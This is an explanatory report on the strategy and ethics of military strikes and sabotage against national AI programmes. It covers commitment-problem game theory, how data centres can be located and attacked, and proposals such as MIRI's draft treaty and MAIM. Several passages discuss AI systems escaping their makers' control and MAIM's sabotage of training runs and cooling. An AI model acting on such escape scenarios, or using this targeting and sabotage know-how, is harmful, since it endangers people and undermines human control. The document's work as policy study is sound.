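# Support for pre-emptive military strikes on AI programmes, and the ethics of such strikes

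## What is a pre-emptive strike on an AI programme?

Newspapers and pollsters tend to use "pre-emptive strike on an AI programme" to mean a military attack by one state to stop another state, or a company based there, from completing an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system. An AI programme consists of the data centres, chips, trained models and people involved in developing such a system.

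A head of government might consider a pre-emptive strike after intelligence officers warn that a rival is perhaps months away from an AI system that would let it dominate every other country, or that might escape its makers' control. The leader can order an attack while the system is unfinished, or wait and risk learning that the warning was right only when it is too late to act. If the warning was wrong, though, an attack would start a war for nothing.

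In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes recommends that the American government run a scenario exercise to work out when and how it might step in to keep China from building human-level AI. Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing the technology, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The leader's dilemma over whether to step in is hardest when the rival is close. But Stokes warns that the phases might blur, because the technology may not arrive at a single moment or in a way that outsiders can observe.

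### What the rival would be building

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

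Much of the worry is about how fast AGI might turn into something stronger. AI systems can help write the code and run the experiments that produce the next AI systems. If each generation is better at this work than the last, progress speeds up. People call this process recursive self-improvement, and they call a very fast version of it an "intelligence explosion". During an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months, which would matter little in most arms races, could grow until nobody else can catch up.

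A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Rendall and colleagues collect several ways writers think superintelligence might provide one. It might find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would cancel the adversary's nuclear deterrent. They also report the doubts of the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes, even those backed by superintelligence. Stokes is also wary of assuming that whoever builds AGI wins. A state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a tolerable cost, and sometimes it might fail. How much a leader should fear a rival's programme depends heavily on who is right, and the leader would have to decide before anyone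 knew.

### Why the targets are large and hard to hide

An AI model is a file that is easy to hide, but the machinery used to train it is not. Training an advanced model requires a vast number of calculations on a huge amount of data. Thousands of specialised chips do this work at once, and developers pack them close together because they constantly exchange results. According to *AI data centers*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, frontier AI needs warehouses of chips that use as much power as small cities. The largest go from empty land to working order in under two years.

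The biggest site that Epoch AI tracks, at New Carlisle in Indiana, serves the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that the site's computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

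Epoch AI produces these figures without classified information. It starts from company announcements and news reports, then studies permits and satellite images, and sometimes infers a site's computing power from the cooling equipment visible outside. A government with its own spy satellites could presumably do better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues for using satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not enough by themselves.

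But a leader who knows where a data centre is may still not know what it is running, and so what a strike would destroy. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to identify very large sites but leaves plenty of room for error. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and together they can provide a lot of computing power. One data centre may also run many jobs at once, and its exterior doesn't show which of them, if any, is training the system the leader fears. Rendall and colleagues make the broader point that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count.

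Most of the facilities that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, even though it uses a lower size threshold for sites elsewhere. So while Stokes considers an American attack on China, many of the most visible targets are American. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the reverse case, in which adversaries might come to think the United States is on track for a decisive strategic advantage and go to war to prevent it. It examines how Washington could persuade them that it would not use such an advantage to dominate them.

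### Pre-emption and prevention

Strategists use the word "pre-emptive" more narrowly than newspapers do. They call a strike pre-emptive only if the attacking state believes an enemy attack is imminent and strikes to forestall it. If no attack is imminent and the aim is to stop a danger that may arise later, the strike is preventive. A state that pre-empts believes the enemy has already decided on war, so it can choose only whether to strike first, while a state considering a preventive strike can choose whether to start a war at all, and usually when.

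The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack of June 5, 1967, which opened the Six Day War. Egypt had moved tens of thousands of troops into the Sinai peninsula, and a new defence treaty linked all of Israel's neighbours except Lebanon. After three weeks of tension, Israel's air force attacked air bases in Egypt, Syria and Jordan and destroyed about 80% of those countries' warplanes on the ground. In its decision, the Israeli government described the Arab armies as deployed for an attack on several fronts. An essay from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, treats this as the only pre-emptive war that seems clearly right. It cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who counted only three pre-emptive wars in a century: this one, the First World War and China's intervention in Korea.

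Even the June 1967 war is disputed as an example of pre-emption. Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a “Pre-emptive War”*, traces the idea back to an 1837 border incident between the United States and British Canada, which also gave lawyers their test of imminence. Kurtulus derives three conditions for a pre-emptive attack: an acute crisis with both sides' forces on high alert, offensive weapons on both sides that are vulnerable to attack, and rough equality in offensive strength. Kurtulus concludes that June 1967 did not meet all of these conditions. On this account, a sincere belief that the enemy is about to attack is not enough either, because if the belief is false, the result is an unintentional war.

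Osirak is a much clearer case of prevention. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed this French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad before Iraq had started it up. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make material for nuclear weapons. No Iraqi bomb existed, and no Iraqi attack was on its way. (Whether the raid slowed Iraq's nuclear efforts or spurred them on is another matter.)

Most proposed strikes on AI programmes resemble Osirak far more than June 1967. Suppose that a rival is halfway through training what its engineers hope will be AGI. Before the rival could deliberately harm anyone abroad with the system, the training would have to succeed, the rival would have to turn the result into usable power, and its leaders would have to decide to use it. Training the system does not amount to an order to attack. Kurtulus's conditions also fit poorly. The rival's forces may not be on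 alert, and a half-trained model is not yet an offensive weapon. The two sides may well be roughly equal in strength, but the attacker fears losing that equality later.

The label fits even worse when the attacker fears that the rival will lose control of its own system. Rendall and colleagues count such a loss of control among the three great dangers of a race, and it would threaten the rival's people along with everyone else. The rival may have no hostile plan, and the attacker would be trying to prevent an accident, though possibly an enormous one.

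A strike on an AI programme would count as pre-emptive if the rival had finished its system and was about to use it, say to disable another country's nuclear forces. One could argue that an earlier strike would also count, because AI changes what "imminent" should mean. If an intelligence explosion took only weeks and nobody could resist the resulting system, the last chance to act might come before the rival began preparing an attack. I think this is a serious argument for prevention, since it makes no sense to wait for a rival to mass troops if it never needs to. But the earlier strike would still be preventive, because no attack would be imminent in the ordinary sense.

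The choice of word also matters outside academia. Kurtulus points out that leaders have an incentive to use "pre-emptive" because it sounds defensive and so helps legitimise what may be plain aggression. Poll respondents asked about a "pre-emptive strike" may well picture an enemy about to attack, when the proposal is to bomb a building where engineers are training a model.

### From spying to bombing

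Bombing is the most extreme action a state might take against a rival's AI programme. A milder one is spying, to learn how far the rival has got or to steal its models. Stokes wants the United States to prepare to steal AGI technology, or reverse engineer it, if China develops it first. Sabotage goes further. An infiltrator could damage equipment, and hackers could corrupt a training run or shut down the cooling. Under the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks it. MAIM covers both cyberattacks and bombing.

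A kinetic strike is an attack that uses physical force, such as bombs or missiles, as opposed to a cyberattack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". A cyberattack is easier to hide, because the victim may not know who did it or may think the equipment failed on its own. A missile strike is obviously an attack, and it can also kill the people who work in the building. This report deals mainly with kinetic strikes and discusses quieter methods mostly as alternatives or first steps towards them.

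Data centres have already come under military attack. On March 1, 2026, during the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that all three went offline, with outages in banking and payments. Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia, in the British defence institute RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, attribute the Bahrain damage to debris from a nearby strike. But according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian state media claimed that Iran deliberately targeted the site because it supported American forces.

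In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers*, Connor Martin concludes that data centres are hard to defend because they are large, immobile and hard to conceal, and hard to replace because they are expensive.

These attacks show that drones can put data centres out of action. They are weaker evidence that states will attack to hold back a rival's AI. Jarnecki and Sylvia think Iran may have wanted to impose economic costs, to affect or learn about military computing, and to disrupt daily life. They do not list stopping the development of advanced AI as a motive. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Martin expects Ukraine's attacks to set back Russian AI, because Yandex will struggle to replace its American-designed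 chips, but Russia is so far behind the leaders that the effect on the global race will be minimal.

### Why the question has become practical

AI already does part of the leading laboratories' research. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, that in October its AI agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the harder tasks of writing code to run finished models. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work, and a task of a few hours is much smaller than a research programme. Still, a company now measures the first stage of recursive self-improvement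 and publishes the figures, which foreign intelligence services can read.

It is less clear that either superpower has a rival close to building AGI. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. An American president deciding soon whether to strike would probably be relying on a forecast of China's intentions as well as its technology.

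The leading AI states, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Iraq had none in 1981, so Israel could bomb Osirak without fear of nuclear retaliation. Some American data centres are in third countries, such as Amazon's in the Gulf, but a strike on either superpower's main sites would hit its home territory, and it could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

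## Why might a state choose to strike first?

Political scientists have an explanation for how one government might attack another even when both think clearly and would prefer peace. On this account, a leader would not have to be reckless or panicking to bomb a superpower's data centres, even though the superpower could respond with nuclear weapons.

### The commitment problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that even the winner of a war loses people and money. The two states could have agreed beforehand to the same division they end up with after the war, and kept what the fighting destroyed. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the two sides didn't find a deal they both preferred to fighting, not just that a leader expected the gains to exceed the losses.

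Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that superintelligence could cancel nuclear deterrence, gives two main explanations for why states fail to agree on a deal that would avoid war. States may bluff or hide their true strength and resolve, so each misjudges what the other would accept. Or they may know of a deal that both prefer to war, but one would later have a reason to break it and no higher authority could enforce it. Political scientists call this inability to make a believable promise a commitment problem.

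Fearon argues that decline alone, though often given as the reason, doesn't explain why a declining power attacks a rising one. The rising state wants to avoid war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions, now and in future, that would make an attack pointless. But once it is strong, nothing forces it to keep making them. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a Political Violence at a Glance blog post on this theory, notes that both states would welcome a guarantee against later exploitation, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state dominates. The declining state may therefore fight while it still can.

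*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause this problem. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can concede enough today to make up for what its rival is about to lose. No immediate concession is big enough to offset a large, rapid shift, so the rising state must also promise future concessions, and it will soon want to break those promises. Powell finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks, where each side gains by striking first, and in disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger. The temptation to attack therefore has much the same source in pre-emption and prevention, though the distinction may matter a great deal in law.

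Powell describes another reason to fight, which is the continuing cost of deterrence. A state may prefer to fight a war that might remove the threat rather than pay to deter an enemy every year, indefinitely. An AI race could raise that cost considerably, since each side would have to keep buying chips and power stations just to stay level.

People apply this theory to AI because recursive self-improvement, if it works as some expect, would shift power about as far and as fast as can be imagined. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, argues that hidden information and commitment problems both raise the risk of war, and that commitment problems raise it more.

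*Demonstrating Restraint* explains why an American promise not to abuse such power would be especially hard to believe. Penalties that look serious today might look trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer and stronger. Even if the present government is sincere, its successors may not be, or it may change its mind as domination comes within reach.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented, and the model is much simpler than Powell's. Two states compete over a prize that is worth 1 each year. Next year's prize counts 0.9 as much as this year's, the following year's counts 0.81, and so on, so having the prize every year is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If the states go to war, the winner takes the prize every year from then on.

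The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5 and would lose 2 by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to it. If the rising state would also lose 2, war is worth 3 to that state as well. War would therefore leave them 6 in total, while peace would give them 10 to share. Both would prefer any deal worth more than 3 to each of them, such as an even split every year, which would be worth 5 to each.

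The rising state can credibly promise only a limited amount. This year it can give up at most all of this year's prize, which is 1. From next year it will offer only enough to prevent a war, which is whatever war would then be worth to the declining state, or zero if that value is negative.

Now suppose that the rising state is about to complete AGI, and that the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 by next year. War would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 to the declining state, so it could no longer credibly threaten to fight and would get nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, while war today is worth 3, so it strikes now.

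If the declining state's chance of winning will fall by only 0.05, war next year will still be worth 0.45 × 10 − 2 = 2.5. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, which is more than the 3 it expects from war now, so it can accept a deal. If its chance will fall by more than about 0.08, war now is worth more than waiting.

| Coming change in the chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of war today | Most that waiting can be worth | Choice |
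|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Strike |
| 0.5 to 0.45 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 | Wait |
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Wait |

In the last row the state doesn't strike, even though it knows it will soon be almost helpless, because war at a cost of 4.5 is worth only 0.5 to it, less than one more good year. This is how nuclear weapons prevent war in the model. They make war so bad that the declining state accepts its decline, even though the rising state's promises are no more believable. With the large fall coming, striking is no longer worthwhile once war costs more than 4. A leader who believed that a limited raid would stay limited might put the cost well below that.

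### When the shift is only possible

A real government would not know in advance how far its chances of winning were going to fall. Suppose the large fall will happen with probability *q*, and that otherwise the chance of winning will stay at 0.5. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 3, or 3.7 − 2.7*q*. War today is still worth 3, so striking is the better choice once *q* passes about 26%. A state could therefore start a war over a danger that it thinks will probably never arrive.

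That estimate would depend on several others. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that America's adversaries may doubt whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten their survival. Suppose an adversary thinks the first claim is 60% likely to be true, and that each of the others is 60% likely if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then about 22%, and the adversary waits. If each figure is 65% instead, the chance is about 27%, and it strikes. Leaders don't decide on wars by multiplying percentages, but the example shows how small changes of opinion on three uncertain questions could be enough to change the decision.

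Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm, rather than from trends such as one economy outgrowing another. If a rival can see that decision being made, it can threaten war in advance, so a sensible government will decide not to arm and peace holds. But if a state can arm secretly, it may be tempted to do so and reveal the result when it is too late for its rival to object. The rival knows this, and so may attack on ambiguous evidence, sometimes against a state that was not arming at all. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

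AI falls awkwardly between the open and the secret case. Satellites can see a data centre, but they can't see a better training method or a government's plans for the finished system. There may not even be a decision to detect. A company could expand its computing power to serve paying customers, and its government might learn only later that the result was AGI. A threat of the form "stop or we attack" works badly if neither side can tell whether the other has stopped. (How a government might get the estimate wrong is a large subject of its own.)

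More information wouldn't always help, either. Powell notes that Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, and became more willing to fight as it learned what they were. An inspection that found a rival's AI programme harmless would ease fears, but one that found it three months from success might prompt an attack.

### Two different fears

The rising state in the example gets what it wants and then uses its power. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an essay on deterring states from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), adds the danger that a state rushing to gain superiority will lose control of its AI. It treats both dangers as reasons for the kind of sabotage that MAIM envisages. Either fear could lead a government to bomb the same building, but the two have quite different implications as reasons for bombing it.

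A government that fears domination is afraid that its rival will succeed in building superintelligence, but would gladly build it first itself. It might also be satisfied if both countries advanced at the same speed, or if the rival found a way to commit itself to restraint.

A government that fears loss of control worries that its rival will fail to control its own AI. The rival's good intentions are little comfort, because nobody can make promises on behalf of a system they don't control. Advancing at the same speed doesn't help, because there are then two dangerous projects. Unless the government has some reason to think that its own engineers are much more careful, its own programme threatens it just as the rival's does.

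Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each country's programme has an independent 20% chance of producing a system that escapes control. If both programmes run, the chance that at least one system escapes is 36%. If one country bombs the other's programme and continues its own, the chance falls to 20%, but it has also started a war. It could achieve the same reduction without killing anyone by stopping its own programme, even if the other country continued. If both countries stop, the chance falls to zero.

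In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against the United States racing for superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could overpower the armed forces of a superpower. If so, a superintelligence that escaped control could overpower the country that built it. They add that racing encourages developers to finish before they have adequate ways to control the system. They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather that neither raced, and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. On this view, each country needs a way to check that the other has stopped racing.

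*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the American research institute RAND, presents a set of game models with broadly similar results. When Root adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to the model, the players may cooperate under some conditions to limit the technology's spread.

Rendall and colleagues discuss a 2024 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use the time to work on safety. By the same reasoning, a state that wants to keep building AI could justify bombing a rival as a way to gain time for safety work. This is coherent, but it depends on the state slowing down afterwards. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration, which has said it wants "global AI dominance", is much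 concerned with whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. If a government attacks a rival in the name of safety and then continues at full speed, its rivals will reasonably conclude that its aim was to win the AI race.

Stopping its own programme would also help a government with the commitment problem, because a rival with less to fear from it has less reason to strike first. But a country that stops alone may be dominated by one that did not. Most governments would probably have both fears, so they could not decide whether to stop just by being consistent.

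### How likely is such an attack?

In their RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine whether that race would lead to war. They assume that progress towards AGI will continue and ask how governments would respond.

They name four variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, including how fast it will come and how long it will last; how well a preventive attack would work; what it would cost; and whether leaders already think that conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025) quotes all four in full in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Conflict here includes extreme demands that a rival makes once it is stronger, even if it never attacks. The worked example assumed that the rival would make such demands. A government that expected life under a stronger rival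 to be tolerable would have much less reason to fight.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which the pressure might lead to an attack. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This reverses the usual picture, in which the country that is behind attacks out of desperation.

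The worked example suggests one reason why a monopolist might be the more dangerous party. If the cost of war stays at 2 but the declining state has a 0.9 chance of winning today, as the only owner of AGI might, war is worth 7 to it. It would then strike over a fall of only about 0.03, compared with 0.08 for a state with an even chance. It could win most of what is at stake by fighting, so even a small decline would make sharing look worse. The monopolist would also have seen for itself that AGI was possible and useful, whereas a state trying to prevent the first AGI would be acting on a forecast.

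Much depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. As Clark reports, Burdette and Demelash think the odds of attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, and expect the first country to get it to keep its lead. If AI instead spreads gradually through the economy and the armed forces, countries that are behind will think they have time to catch up. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which the participants who thought AGI would reward the first mover also recommended a more aggressive American response.

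Clark concludes that leaders who are alerted to powerful AI and take it seriously may regulate it better, but may also be more willing to go to war over it. Keeping leaders ignorant is not an attractive alternative. Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks less rewarding by spreading AGI development across many protected data centres, so that no single strike could end it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if states understand this, then China or Russia would rationally see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. They think the United States could race to build it without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. A project that large, they think, probably couldn't be kept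 secret. They admit that provoking an American nuclear attack would be as bad for the attacker as letting the project finish. But they say an adversary might think that it could destroy enough data centres and chip factories in a limited attack, with cyber weapons or conventional bombs, and that Washington would also want to avoid nuclear war.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage and the well-informed states to show advocates of racing what their own premises imply, without claiming that those premises are true. Burdette and Demelash estimate how likely war is when leaders may well not hold such beliefs. One could accept both papers and think that war is unlikely now but would become much more likely if governments adopted the views of the people building the technology. *Demonstrating Restraint*, which surveys this debate, puts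 Burdette and Demelash at the low end of estimates of how likely preventive conflict is, and the proposers of MAIM at the high end.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, take a middle position. They give several reasons to doubt that either superpower would attack. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A strike might not destroy the rival's programme. And it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power to stop something that looks like ordinary computing from the outside. But they also note that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large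 share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war that neither side had planned as a strike on AI.

The first of those reasons for doubt may not last. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but policy is better evidence of what a government believes than a slogan. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips, and now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that really expected the first country to reach AGI to rule the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy advanced chips.

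### Two Cold War precedents

The early history of nuclear weapons is the closest thing to a test of these arguments. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with them, and most observers expected the Soviet Union to build its own before long.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, remembered mostly as a pacifist and an opponent of nuclear weapons, argued in the late 1940s that the United States and its allies should use those years to press the Soviet Union, under threat of war, to accept an international authority that would control atomic energy. He expected Moscow to give way. For some time he denied having supported preventive war, but he admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959 and agreed that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

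Russell held both of the fears described above. He dreaded Soviet domination, but he also thought that a world of several nuclear powers would sooner or later destroy itself, whoever was to blame. His remedy fits the second fear, because the international authority would have taken over America's bombs too. The United States did propose international control, in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but it issued no ultimatum when the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and a year later President Truman publicly rejected preventive war. The only nuclear monopoly in history therefore ended without an attack to preserve it, which is a reason not to make too much of the relative danger of monopolists. But this is a single case, and the American position was weaker than it sounds, because the stockpile was small and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack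 by overrunning western Europe.

Fifteen years later, American officials considered an actual strike, on China's nuclear programme. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the planning from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave danger, and in 1963 the military drew up options ranging from sabotage to air attack. That July, Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or tolerate American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

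In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied whether to attack China's nuclear programme and advised against it. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the military balance very little, since the United States would remain overwhelmingly stronger and China would have every reason to be careful. He thought an attack would probably delay the programme by only a few years, and American intelligence couldn't be sure it had found all the important sites. Analysts knew less about the programme than they thought, and wrongly expected the first bomb to use plutonium instead of enriched uranium. An unprovoked attack would also do serious political damage to the United States. On September 15, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an attack, and the president agreed. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

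In terms of the worked example, officials judged that American power would fall only slightly and that war would do too much harm for what it would achieve. The harm from war would be an even stronger reason not to attack an AI programme in China or the United States today, because both now have nuclear weapons. The judgement about lost power is harder to apply to AGI. By 1964 officials had nearly two decades of experience of what nuclear weapons could and couldn't do for the countries that owned them, and nobody has such experience of AGI.

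## Who has proposed such strikes, or threats of them, and on what terms?

American officials debated attacking China's nuclear programme in secret, and historians learned how far the planning had gone only when documents were declassified. People now argue publicly, in magazines and think-tank reports, about attacking AI programmes. Some AI safety campaigners want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which states would enforce by bombing as a last resort. The proposers of MAIM want rival powers to deter one another by threatening sabotage. Stokes wants the American government to work out whether and how it could stop China from building AGI. These proposals involve different attackers and different reasons for attacking, though headlines make them sound much the same.

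### Enforcing a ban

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause their most advanced work for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, thought this was far too little. In a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called on governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, including military ones, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower that cap over time and track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement started building a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war less than a breach of the ban.

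Yudkowsky believes that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. This is the most extreme form of the fear of losing control, so it makes no difference whether the builder is a friend or an enemy. Under his proposal, the attackers would also have given up their own programmes, so nobody could accuse them of bombing a competitor to win the race.

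Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some thought the article proposed nuclear strikes. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, gave a similar impression. In notes on Twitter, later added to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky replied that the proposal was for states to use lawful force under a treaty, not for individuals to attack anyone. Yudkowsky said the strikes would use conventional weapons and the taboo on using nuclear weapons first should stay, but the allies should destroy the data centre even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vice's headline misrepresented what Yudkowsky wanted governments to do, though the TIME article did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

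Yudkowsky wants the allies to announce all this well in advance, so that nobody misjudges them. For example, the United States, Britain and China might be convinced that a large Russian cluster could kill everyone, while Russia thinks it can deter them by promising to answer any attack with nuclear weapons. If they attacked anyway, the result would be a nuclear war that Russia might have avoided by believing them. Yudkowsky thinks the allies should be clear about their intentions even if they turn out to be wrong about AI. They would intend to carry out the threat, but its purpose is to make a strike unnecessary. He also thinks threatening force is morally not very different from using it, so he wants supporters of a treaty to be honest about the deaths it could cause.

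Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky accepted that attacking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, and offered Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent. A commenter on the forum's copy objected that the raid was unlawful, and said they knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-signatory that has not attacked first.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue at length for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes much more precisely how enforcement might work. Its drafters admit that they are not experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

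Under the draft, member states would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than leading companies already use. They would also keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in sites that a new international agency could monitor. Non-members could not own such chips.

The treaty's clauses on force, headed "Protective Actions", would let a member act if it had credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, was trying or about to try to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. The member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them in a military attack. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the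 attacker could not use it to annex territory or overthrow a government. The attacker would also publish a statement of what it was targeting and what would make it stop.

In practice, the threshold for an attack is lower than "trying to build superintelligence" suggests. The draft elsewhere defines any unauthorised development above the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a member would need evidence of a large training run, but not of the engineers' aims. It could also attack on its own judgement. The agency's 15-member council, where the five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto, would review the attack only afterwards. If AI progress is as fast as the drafters fear, a government could call almost any case an emergency and skip the sanctions.

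To leave the treaty, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters. Members could still attack it later if it resumed dangerous AI work. Members promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action, but the most likely target is a country that never signed and so never made that promise.

MIRI's researchers have since written a longer version of the proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a coalition led by the United States and China. David Abecassis and colleagues call this a defensive military coalition and compare it to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. If both superpowers joined, enforcement would mostly mean pressing smaller countries, few of which could fight back effectively.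 The nuclear risk that Yudkowsky accepted would be much greater if China, Russia or the United States stayed out, and getting them to join is the hardest part of the diplomacy.

### Mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which could begin without a treaty. If either superpower made a bid for AI dominance, the other might sabotage it, and so might any other capable state. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

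A state would begin by spying on the rival's project. Insiders or hackers could then secretly sabotage the training, so that the finished model performed badly and its makers perhaps never learned why. If that was not enough, the state could launch cyberattacks, more or less openly, on the project's cooling or power supply. The next step would be physical attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, the state might threaten things unrelated to AI, and the conflict could widen into a war.

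Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to keep sabotage from escalating. They say governments should explain to one another beforehand what steps they might take, so that nobody mistakes the sabotage of one project for the start of a general war. Governments should also put data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial work.

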